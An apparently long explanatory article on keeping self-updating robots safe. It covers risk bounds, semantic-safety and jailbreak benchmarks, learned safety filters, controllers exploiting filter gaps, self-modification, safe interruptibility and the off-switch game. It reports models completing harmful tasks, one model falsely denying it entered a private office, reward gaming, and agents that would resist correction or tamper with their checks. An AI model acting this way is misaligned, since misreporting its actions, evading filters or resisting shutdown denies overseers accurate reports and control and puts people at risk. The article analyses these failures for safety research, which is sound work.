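Zhou and colleagues propose comparing a new judge with the old one by having each select updates for the same starting system, then having an independent evaluator compare the resulting robots. They propose this because accepting more updates doesn't make a judge better. Luo and colleagues also want a fixed set of examples, covering old and new kinds of failure, to stay in use across versions of the judge.

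### How small risks add up

A robot that keeps changing may pass every safety test and still accumulate a large risk. Suppose each round consists of one update and the work that follows it, and let δ_k be the greatest possible chance of a safety violation in round k. Zhou and colleagues give this bound for K rounds:

chance of at least one violation ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If every δ_k is 0.001, the bound after 500 rounds is 0.5. If the rounds were independent and each had exactly that risk, the true chance would be about 39%. The bound doesn't need the rounds to be independent, which is useful because a hidden fault can carry over from one version to the next. But each δ_k must be valid for the robot as it is in that round, so it can't come from an outdated dynamics model.

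To keep the lifetime risk over 500 rounds to 1%, the robot needs a risk of no more than 0.01/500, or 0.00002, per round. Suppose that one trial can reproduce everything the robot does in a round. If n trials produce no violation, they show at 95% confidence that the risk is below δ when

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.00002, this gives about 150,000 trials without a failure. At one minute each, they would take 104 days of nonstop testing and cover only one round. Testing all 500 rounds this way would take more than 140 years.

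Even that would not be enough, because a test with 95% confidence can wrongly pass one unsafe version in 20. To limit the chance of any such error across all 500 rounds to 5%, each test would need 99.99% confidence and about 460,000 trials.

Making fewer changes reduces the testing each one needs. A robot that updates 50 times instead of 500 can accept ten times the risk per update for the same total risk, so each test needs about 15,000 trials. Simulation is faster than physical testing, but its results apply to the real robot only as far as the simulator is accurate. The most effective measure is to avoid relying on trials for the worst harms. If a safety filter's proof still holds after a change, nobody has to test again whether the robot can stop for a person. Trials can then be used for failures that people can tolerate more often, such as a late delivery.

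The total must also include harm during testing, because a gate can reject a dangerous controller only after someone has tried it or predicted what it would do. Zhou and colleagues therefore count violations during rejected trials, resets and recovery.

### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring old software doesn't repair physical damage, so Luo and colleagues want limits on trials, and a way to stop them, in place before a gate admits any change. Restoring an old controller may not restore the old behaviour either. If the gripper pads have worn smooth, a controller that learned to grasp with new pads may now drop things.

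The restored parts also have to match one another. Suppose the corridor robot's task controller outputs a number between 0 and 1, and another program converts it to a speed. An output of 1 originally meant 0.5 m/s, but an update changed this to 1 m/s. If engineers restore the old controller but not the old conversion program, an output of 0.8 produces 0.8 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. The robot then needs 16 cm to stop instead of 4 cm. Engineers should therefore save and restore the controller, its models, its memory and the software that connects them as one tested set.

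Wei and colleagues found that the effect of a change can depend strongly on the rest of the system. In a simulated kitchen, one set of revisions raised successes from 2 to 37 out of 100 with the AI model used during development. With a newer model, the same revisions raised them from 37 to 83. The benefit grew, but testing the revisions with the first model couldn't have predicted the size of the second result.

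A rejected change can also keep affecting the robot through saved records. While Robo-COP tries a new controller, it saves notes about what fails, such as advice to avoid using the controller for grasping. If the gate then rejects that version, the notes would also discourage the robot from using the old controller. Robo-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified after every decision to adopt or reject a change, so that the robot can test it again. Similarly, if a faulty judge labelled failed grasps as successes in the training data, the robot may learn the same mistake again after a rollback unless someone finds and removes those labels.

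Before a robot switches back to an earlier controller, it should reach a state from which that controller is known to work. A walking robot that switches in mid-stride may be in a position the earlier controller can't handle.

### When safety evidence expires

Each piece of safety evidence applies to particular versions of the robot's parts, so changing a part can make some of the evidence out of date. The table draws on the checks recommended by Luo and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues.

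| What changed | Evidence that no longer applies | What to check before relying on the robot again |
|---|---|---|
| Task controller | trials of the old controller, and the accuracy of alarms trained on its failures | limits, timing and alarms, then supervised trials in old and new conditions |
| Dynamics model | predictions of contact and braking, and any proof that uses them | predictions against new physical measurements |
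| Judge | comparisons between its scores and those of the old judge | judgments against independently checked successes and failures |
| Reset routine | the assumption that every run starts from a safe state | where the reset leaves the robot and nearby objects, and whether the robot can recover |
| Training code | the assumption that new controllers come from the process people tested | the controllers it produces, its access limits, the hidden tests and the external stop |

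A safety filter's proof can still hold after the task controller changes, but a learned alarm may stop working because the new controller may fail in ways that were not in the alarm's training data. Changes to training code can affect every later controller, so testing only the next one may miss a fault that appears several updates later.

Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating only the checks whose assumptions have changed. Repeating every check after every change would be simplest, but they point out that it could require more trials than are available and could itself cause harm. The robot therefore needs a record of the versions and conditions each check covered. For the corridor robot's stopping test, the record might list the robot's brakes, its weight and a dry floor. Fitting the heavier gripper would make that test out of date, but changing the voice used for announcements would not.

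The method depends on someone having listed the right assumptions. If the record left out the robot's weight, the heavier gripper would not trigger a new stopping test. Luo and colleagues say it is an open problem to test such safeguards over several generations of a robot that revises itself.

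## How can a robot respect limits that depend on context?

Most of the limits described so far apply to quantities a sensor can measure, such as a distance, a speed or the tilt of a mug. Many limits on a household robot are harder to measure. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The robot's arm may make the same movement both times.

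Sinha and colleagues contrast physical safety with *semantic safety*, which covers common-sense limits that depend on what things are and mean. Three of their cases show what a purely physical safety filter would miss.

| Case | What distance and force sensors register | What decides whether the action is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Serving peanuts | a bowl moving towards a guest | whether this guest has an allergy |
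| Pouring ammonia into a bucket | liquid leaving a bottle | whether the bucket already contains bleach, because the two give off a poisonous gas |
| Switching off a building's power | a switch moving | whether maintenance is scheduled for that hour |

In the second case, the user may only have asked the robot to clean the kitchen. Most people would take it for granted that the robot won't mix bleach with ammonia, so they wouldn't mention it.

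A barrier function h(x) has one value for each physical state x. Suppose two guests are offered peanuts and only one is allergic. If the bowl is in the same place for both guests, h is the same, so a safety filter based on h lets the robot serve both or neither. Serving neither would be safe, but the robot would do less of its job.

Designers could add the missing facts to the state. But 40 yes-or-no facts give about a trillion combinations, and someone would have to decide which of them are safe for each action. The robot would also have to determine every fact, and Sinha and colleagues note that a robot without a sense of smell can't tell that milk has gone off. They consider it infeasible to list all the semantic limits.

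They also see no sharp boundary between the two kinds of safety, though semantic harms tend to depend more on context and take longer to appear. The corridor robot hits someone within a second of a wrong command, while an allergic reaction may take minutes. A predictive filter that plans half a second ahead would not detect the harm from serving the peanuts.

### Rules in ordinary language

Isaac Asimov wrote his fictional laws of robotics in English, and roboticists asked about them in 2009 said they had no idea how to program them. Language models can now take such rules directly as input. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a list of these rules a *constitution*. They place it at the start of the model's prompt and ask the model whether a proposed action would violate it.

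The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers had argued in Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016) that no simple, fixed set of moral rules could guide robots adequately. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, don't propose a universal set either. Their program generates rules from examples, and people can then edit them for a particular place:

1. Take an ordinary photo from a home or office.
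2. Ask a vision-language model, which reads images and text, for a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator makes the change.
3. Have the model invent several contexts for the new image, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
4. Have it write rules that would exclude the undesirable instructions, and combine rules from many scenes into a constitution.

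The same instruction can be right in one context and wrong in another. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot, but it is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

The same process produced the questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often models agree with human votes on whether an instruction is undesirable. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, more than handwritten constitutions or no constitution. Agreement with another generated constitution rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after a program amended its rules, which tended to make them more general. Very short constitutions rely on the model already being well-intentioned. Long, detailed ones worked better in tests with an adversarial or compromised model.

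An agreement rate of 84.3% means about one disagreement in every six questions. The questions concentrate on risky situations, so a robot doing ordinary housework might do better. But a model could often answer the automatically generated questions without using the image, so the researchers photographed some scenes themselves and wrote instructions such as "place finger under this", where the answer depends on the object. They also demonstrated a robot rejecting actions that broke its constitution, but the 84.3% comes from answers to questions, not from that demonstration.

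Later versions of the benchmark came closer to testing what a robot has to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals and includes generated videos of scenes that become dangerous. In one example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model identifies a risk of electric shock and calculates that the last chance to intervene comes at 3.5 seconds.

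ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026 and tests a reasoning model that gives orders to a separate vision-language-action model. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe orders, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 with the robot system Gemini Robotics 2.5. It contains unsafe requests in disguised wording and measures how often a model resists them. The published scores differ:

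| Account | Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) | 82% | 99.5% |
| UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* | 73.5% | 98.8% |

Both accounts attribute their figures to DeepMind, and neither explains the difference. The benchmark has 1,500 prompts, so if each was tried once, the figures for Argon would mean about 8 or 18 failures. Either way the improvement is large, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. A robot that resists harmful requests may still carry out a harmless one unsafely.

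### Training a model to avoid costly mistakes

Vision-language-action models can also learn limits through training. SafeVLA, released in 2025, uses a constrained Markov decision process, the method described earlier for limiting average harm. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA sets a separate limit for each kind of harm. The designers define the unsafe events, then place the robot in situations likely to cause them. Each event counts toward the limit for that kind of harm during training, and the designers test the trained model in several scenarios.

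SafeVLA reports that, in simulated homes, its method reduced the total penalty for safety violations by about 84% compared with the best earlier method and completed slightly more tasks.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) describes training for the task and for safety separately. A second network uses camera images to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. This approximates the reachability calculation described earlier. When the estimate indicates that the robot can, training rewards progress on the task. Near unsafe states, training only teaches recovery. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and the success rate was 0.13 higher.

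The second network learns from a vision-language model that scores each scene against a written rubric, so nobody has to label every image by hand. But the model may not score a plastic bowl on a hot stove as a hazard. The bowl would then add nothing to the cost, and the robot would not be trained to avoid putting it there. This is another case of the faulty judge problem, which a lower measured cost would not reveal.

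### Adding a safety layer at run time

When safety comes only from training, it depends on what the model outputs. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that uses a barrier function to correct the model's commands, without retraining the model. In the developers' simulated tests, the layer improved the obstacle avoidance rate by about 59% and the task completion rate by about 17%. Task completion probably rose because fewer collisions interrupted the work.

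A robot can also respect limits that depend on context if a vision-language model chooses the limit and a barrier function enforces it. Suppose the corridor robot must stay 0.5 m from most people but 1 m from anyone carrying hot coffee. At 1 m/s, it then has to start braking 1.25 m from that person instead of 0.75 m. The barrier function guarantees that the robot keeps whichever distance the model chooses, but not that the model chooses correctly. If the model mistakes the coffee for a phone, the robot stops half a metre too close.

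This division of work also suits the different speeds of the two parts. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model can find the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That may be good enough for slowly filling a mug, but the corridor robot travels almost a metre in that time, so the braking calculation has to run separately and much faster.

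Other layers use learned judgments throughout. *LEASH* (2026) describes three gates, for the task, the action and the final commitment, that each return a safety score. The experimenters tested them in simulation and on a real robot, with props such as a bowl of fake water. They counted a run as harmful if the robot caused damage or would probably have done so without intervention. The harm rate therefore doesn't reflect how serious the failures were, since an arm about to hit a person is counted the same as one that strikes a table.

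Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot moves. Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people in DeepMind's own tests. These numbers are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 43% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%.

### Predicting the consequences first

A robot can also check an action by simulating what would happen next. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield describes an early version that his team built for a small wheeled robot called an e-puck. Every half second, a "consequence engine" simulated about 30 possible next actions, each covering up to about 70 cm of motion. It then blocked those with bad outcomes for the robot or anyone nearby. The ordinary controller chose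 among the rest, so the engine worked much like a safety filter. The designers could decide whether "bad" meant unsafe, unethical or against a standard.

Winfield and his colleagues tested the engine with other small robots that stood in for people and rolled towards a danger zone representing a hole. When one robot approached, the e-puck moved into its path and diverted it. When two approached at once, the e-puck saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. It often hesitated between them until it was too late, probably because the engine re-evaluated the situation from scratch every half second and the preferred action kept changing. The robots were real, but the scene was simple enough for the team to simulate completely.

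Nobody can easily program a simulation of sweets spilling from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a *world model* instead, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change after each command. It compresses the camera image into a list of numbers z. A second network, trained on examples of failures, gives a margin ℓ(z) that is negative if something has gone wrong. The safety value V then satisfies

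V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(f(z, u)) }

where f(z, u) is the predicted scene after the command u. As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, V is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can, and the filter replaces any command that would make V too low with the one that gives the highest V. The bag can still be upright when this happens, because V falls as soon as the robot is about to lose its last chance to prevent a spill.

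In the experiments, this filter kept a real robot arm from spilling a bag's contents and toppling cluttered objects. It worked with learned controllers and with a person operating the arm remotely. But it doesn't prove that the real robot is safe, because both networks may be wrong. Sinha and colleagues warn that world models struggle to predict events they haven't seen. Researchers can collect examples by spilling sweets many times, but not by releasing poisonous gas, which might not show up on camera anyway.

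World models can also make training safer. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a video model that predicts the robot's progress and its risk of collision, so that a vision-language-action model can practise on imagined attempts. This practice avoids real collisions, but the robot may learn the wrong behaviour if the video model's predictions are wrong.

### Does a more capable model behave more appropriately?

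A robot has to recognise a baby, a loaf of bread and a knife before it can apply a rule about them, so greater capability should help. The gain from Gemini Robotics ER 2 to Argon on ASIMOV-Jailbreak supports this, as does a test by Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images, which left the robots with less context to go on. The article doesn't give the number of tests.

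Another Robocurve test, RoboHarm, complicates the argument. In September 2026, the company asked three models to perform five dangerous tasks with a pair of real robot arms: stab a baby doll, heat a can of compressed air, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a power bank in water, and pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Each model received each instruction 20 times. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

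| Model | Safety refusals in 100 trials | Attempts | Harmful tasks completed | Share of attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 | 61.9% |

MolmoAct2 caused the least harm because it was bad at controlling the arms. It has no way to refuse in words, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. Astra was the most skilful and completed ten times as many harmful tasks as MolmoAct2. If its completion rate per attempt stayed the same, Astra would have to decline about 90 of the 100 requests to cause as little harm.

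Fable refused the doll task every time and never refused the others. The doll instruction was the only one that named a violent act, and the doll was the only human-like target, so the test can't show which of these led to the refusals. Fable heated the compressed-air can in 16 of 20 trials, although the danger is common knowledge. RoboHarm used only one wording and one scene for each task, so other wordings might change the refusal rates considerably. Still, the results show that skill at moving objects can improve much faster than judgment about which objects to move.

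### The right rule and the wrong motion

Sinha and colleagues distinguish between a robot that reasons wrongly about what it should do and one whose actions contradict its reasoning. Lindahl (2025) describes a study that found the first kind of error, in which language models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on such aids compared this to having a leg broken. A constitution could correct this error if the model follows it.

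The second kind is harder to find with written questions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always gave safe and honest answers to written descriptions of the scenarios, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

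Better perception might prevent many of these failures, which supports the case for greater capability. But it would not necessarily make a robot's reports more truthful. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. A supervisor who relied on the robot's own account would have missed the violation, so the evidence has to include an independent record of where the robot went. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in real homes.

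Similar failures occurred on a real arm in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra completed all five harmful tasks it was given, with one trial for each. In two of the tasks, the instruction sounded harmless and only the scene revealed the danger. One was to wipe an object with a wet tissue, but the object was a bare computer memory module. The other was to carry a cup of water along a path that crossed such a module. The researchers concluded that Astra hadn't based its safety judgment on what it saw. They didn't establish whether it failed to recognise the module or recognised it and went ahead anyway, and these two failures would need different remedies.

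*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also argues that yes-or-no questions and rule-following tests don't show whether a model understands hazards. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a longer sequence. These tasks evaluate the model's decisions more fully, but a good decision can still lead to a bad movement. A robot may correctly decide to keep a cup of water away from the memory module, then lose its grip and spill the water.

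Google DeepMind doesn't present its robot models as a replacement for certified safety equipment. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. But the company describes its models' ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use its robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

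## Do the safeguards hold for a controller more capable than its designers?

Certified stops and safety filters work whether or not the robot's model represents the danger, so they might hold however capable the task controller becomes. This argument is strongest for the corridor robot. A correct filter handles every acceleration the task controller can request, so the proof already covers the worst that any controller could do, however capable it is.

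Engineers who rely on external limits also have less to verify, because the filter can stay small while the controller grows. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but accepts that people can verify and control a simple, unchanging program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. A braking filter is not much more complicated than such a program.

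The argument is valid, so it can fail only if one of its premises is false. The premises are that the filter judges every state correctly, the list of harms is complete, the controller affects the world only through commands the filter checks, and nothing changes the filter. A controller that searches well is more likely than a weak one to find cases where these premises are false.

### How strong search finds the gaps

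Suppose a learned filter wrongly approves one dangerous plan for every 10,000 plans it checks. If a controller proposes a single random plan, there is a 0.01% chance that the plan is dangerous and gets approved. If it proposes 10,000 independent plans, the chance that the filter approves at least one dangerous plan is 63%, and with 50,000 plans it is over 99%. The controller then chooses the highest-scoring approved plan. Dangerous plans may well score highest, because leaving out necessary braking saves time.

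Training can have the same effect over many runs. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings, which explains how a robot can learn to work well with it. By the same reasoning, a robot can learn where an imperfect filter is too lenient.

A proof that a safety filter prevents unsafe actions holds only within the filter's model. If the model overstates how well the robot can brake on a polished ramp, the filter lets the robot go too fast there. A controller that looks for the fastest route may then come to prefer the ramp.

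A capable controller may also cause harms that nobody listed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of simple test environments for learning agents. Its specification problems include side effects (damage that the reward doesn't mention) and reward gaming (scoring well without doing the intended job). *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) cites a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The corridor robot might similarly push trolleys in front of a fire exit to keep its own route clear. The filter would allow this because the robot would touch nobody. A less capable controller might never discover that moving the trolleys saves time.

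The filter checks the robot's motor commands but not its speech. If technicians tend to raise the speed limit after the robot reports that a delivery is late, training will reinforce those reports, whether or not they are true. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that a machine more intelligent than its human gatekeepers could persuade them to release it. As a partial remedy, they discuss asking it only questions with a few fixed answers that people can check. A scientist with two possible cancer cures, each needing three years of work, could ask which to test first. A wrong answer would waste three years, but it couldn't introduce a harmful cure that the scientist hadn't designed. They regard such confinement as a stopgap. A robot limited to a few fixed phrases would also be less useful.

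Finally, the robot may change the filter. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a humanoid that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. Running the filter on a separate computer prevents the robot from patching it but not from damaging it. Designers would also have to list the filter's computer, cables and sensors among the things the robot must not damage.

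None of these failures requires intent, if intent means that the controller represents the safeguard and chooses an action because that action gets past the safeguard. They can happen when search or training favours actions that score well and some of those actions happen to avoid the safeguard. An automatic update meant to reduce delays can even remove the filter, if the filter's check causes them. Deliberate deception, such as behaving well during tests to get a chance to disable the filter later, does require intent. Failures without intent are easier to find because the controller isn't hiding them, but the tests still have to include the situations in which they occur. Software agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, but this is not evidence about robots, because a robot's motor commands can be made to pass through a physical safety filter.

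### Would a capable robot rewrite its own goals?

Designers would have less to fear from self-modification if a capable robot had no incentive to misuse it. Everitt and colleagues prove when an idealised agent lacks that incentive. The agent has a *utility function*, which scores each moment between 0 and 1, and the agent gives later moments less weight. Each of its actions can also replace its policy or its utility function. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because the policy already includes a fixed learning rule.

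In the paper's main example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest score. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose the corridor robot could do the same. It currently scores 0.6 per time step for its deliveries, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so its expected total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. If it rewrote its utility function to give 1 at every step, it would stand still from the next step on.

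| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the present one | the one it will have then | 6 | 0.6 |

A hedonistic agent makes the change, and in the worst case it then acts only to keep itself running. An ignorant agent doesn't predict that the change will affect its behaviour, so it is indifferent between the options and may rewrite or damage itself by accident. A realistic agent rejects the change because it predicts that it would stop delivering. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only modifications that leave its behaviour equally good by its original utility function.

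The result holds even if the agent can make any modification at any time. But it assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, knows what each modification would do, and starts with a utility function that captures what people want. A neural network trained by trial and error is unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the agent's inputs. A realistic delivery robot would keep its original goal, but it might interfere with the scanner that counts its deliveries.

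Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that goal stability also has a serious drawback. A realistic agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. The theorem also doesn't give the agent a reason to leave a safety filter alone. If the utility function counts only deliveries and the filter slows them down, removing the filter increases the score. The designers could include safety in the utility function, but they would then have to specify it correctly from the start.

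### Can something simple control something powerful?

Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, the slides for a workshop talk, doubts that external limits can work for very powerful systems. He writes that to control a powerful entity, "the controlling entity must be at least as powerful", and concludes that an AI much more powerful than people and their tools could be controlled only by itself. Its teachers would therefore have to give it stable ethical constraints before it became able to stop people, by force or persuasion, from switching it off. He wants it to change itself in small, reversible steps that add to what it knows, remain provisional and are rated based on experience.

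The slides give no argument for the premise, and it has clear counterexamples. The F-16's collision avoidance system can override the pilot, even though only the pilot can fly a combat mission. Brakes that are stronger than a robot's motors can stop it without being more intelligent than its controller.

A more precise version of the premise is the law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics that Yampolskiy cites. Under this law, a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. For the corridor robot, full braking is enough to counter every dangerous request for acceleration. But a filter for the robot's speech would need to recognise any sentence that might mislead a nurse, including true sentences that leave something out. Steunebrink's premise is therefore much more plausible for speech than for braking.

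Yampolskiy's own argument is about the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He asks whether people could have both safety and control with complete certainty, and describes four ways in which a self-driving car might respond when a passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
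- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control, in which a machine follows orders literally, is impossible because someone could give the order "Disobey!", which the machine violates whether it obeys or not. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge, and he considers implicit and aligned control compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He also argues that if malicious people can't control an AI, everyone else has lost control of it too.

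The "Disobey!" order shows that no machine can obey every possible sentence, but a car can reject that order and still brake for pedestrians. Similarly, designers can restrict what users may order without giving up their own control. Yampolskiy's argument also relies heavily on demanding complete certainty, which he defends by arguing that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But hospitals can reasonably accept a small, known risk from a corridor robot, and he acknowledges that a system with limited capability and autonomy could be very beneficial at limited risk.

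Yampolskiy also quotes an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might think of, so a single working design would refute it. Yampolskiy's argument is a good reason to distrust promises of complete control over a system of unlimited capability, but it does little to show that a filter can't keep a robot half a metre from people.

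### Staying open to correction

A robot can stay within its physical limits and still become impossible to teach. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call a self-modifying agent *teachable* if it can still learn from new corrections, limits and goals after any series of permitted changes to itself. They argue that tests of present behaviour can miss the loss of this ability.

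Suppose the corridor robot learns from completed deliveries and from nurses' corrections, and can adjust how much weight it gives each. Corrections often slow it down, so optimising for faster deliveries may gradually reduce their weight to almost nothing. The robot would still keep half a metre from people and might deliver medicine faster. But if the hospital introduced a rule against entering certain rooms at night, the nurses' corrections would do little to make the robot follow it. Optimisation alone can cause this, even if the robot has no intent to resist the nurses.

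The experimental evidence for this is weak. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data, stopping some at a fixed limit and letting others continue. Accuracy was almost the same, 91.7% with the limit and 91.5% without it. The same corrective training then helped the longer-trained classifiers about 12% less, but the spread in the results was several times larger than that difference. The classifiers also didn't modify their own learning rules. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy example, and it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a robot.

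One proposed safeguard is an admission gate that accepts a self-modification only if the modified agent performs at least as well as before and remains teachable enough. To measure teachability, testers would give the agent a fixed set of corrections and see how much its behaviour changes, including in situations the corrections didn't mention. The agent must not be able to edit the gate.

Someone who relies on hard limits might argue that they matter more than teachability, since a good filter would stop even an unteachable robot from running anyone over. Wang and colleagues agree that hard limits are often the best immediate protection, but point out that they govern what the robot does now and can't ensure that it will learn a new rule later. A stronger argument is that engineers can restore a protected copy of an earlier, teachable version. But the robot would lose whatever it had learned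 since then, and someone would first have to notice that it had stopped learning. Teachability also has a risk, because a robot that learns readily from people can learn bad habits from them, so designers have to decide whose corrections count.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

People often correct a robot by stopping it. An off switch on a separate circuit works regardless of what the robot has learned, but a robot that learns from being stopped may start to avoid the switch or the people who use it.

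Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its job, outdoor work earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to avoid the more valuable work, although the person meant to protect it from the rain.

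A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if, after repeated interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. It should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. The proposed way to achieve this is to have the interruption temporarily replace the robot's chosen command, for example with "stop". The replacement can also be a longer manoeuvre, which a humanoid needs because it can't simply freeze mid-stride.

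Some learning algorithms then ignore the interruptions without further changes. *Q-learning* estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking the command a in the state s by moving its estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is a possible next command. The maximum means that the algorithm values the next state by the best command available there, even if the robot does something else. *Sarsa*, a similar algorithm, uses the command that the robot actually carries out:

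r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the warehouse robot does one job at a time. Going outside earns nothing, but the robot can then carry in a box for a reward of 1. If someone interrupts it, it stops and earns 0. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot goes out. If someone interrupts half the time, Sarsa gives going outside an average value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by having it use a command drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

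The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and enough uninterrupted practice to try every command in every state infinitely often. Interruptions can become more frequent over time, but not so quickly that they prevent this practice. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so high capability doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. But a robot that accounts for future interruptions when maximising its reward will generally avoid them.

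Many robot controllers instead use algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all of these methods can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization, are not safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

Safe interruptibility also conflicts with the aim of having robots learn from their safety filters. Wu and colleagues' four-legged robots performed well partly because they learned to move in ways that rarely triggered their filter. A robot whose learning ignores interruptions won't learn to avoid them, and the warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain. Designers may want a robot to learn from its filter's interventions but not from a person's use of the off switch, so its software has to distinguish the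 two.

### The off-switch game

A robot might also have a positive reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

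Suppose the corridor robot is about to deliver a dose of medicine. It estimates a 70% chance that the patient needs the dose, which would make the delivery worth +10, and a 30% chance that a doctor has cancelled it, which would make the delivery worth −20. A nurse knows which is true.

- If the robot delivers the dose without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
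- If it waits, the nurse allows the useful delivery and stops the harmful one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Waiting is therefore worth 6 more than the next best option. In general, if U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

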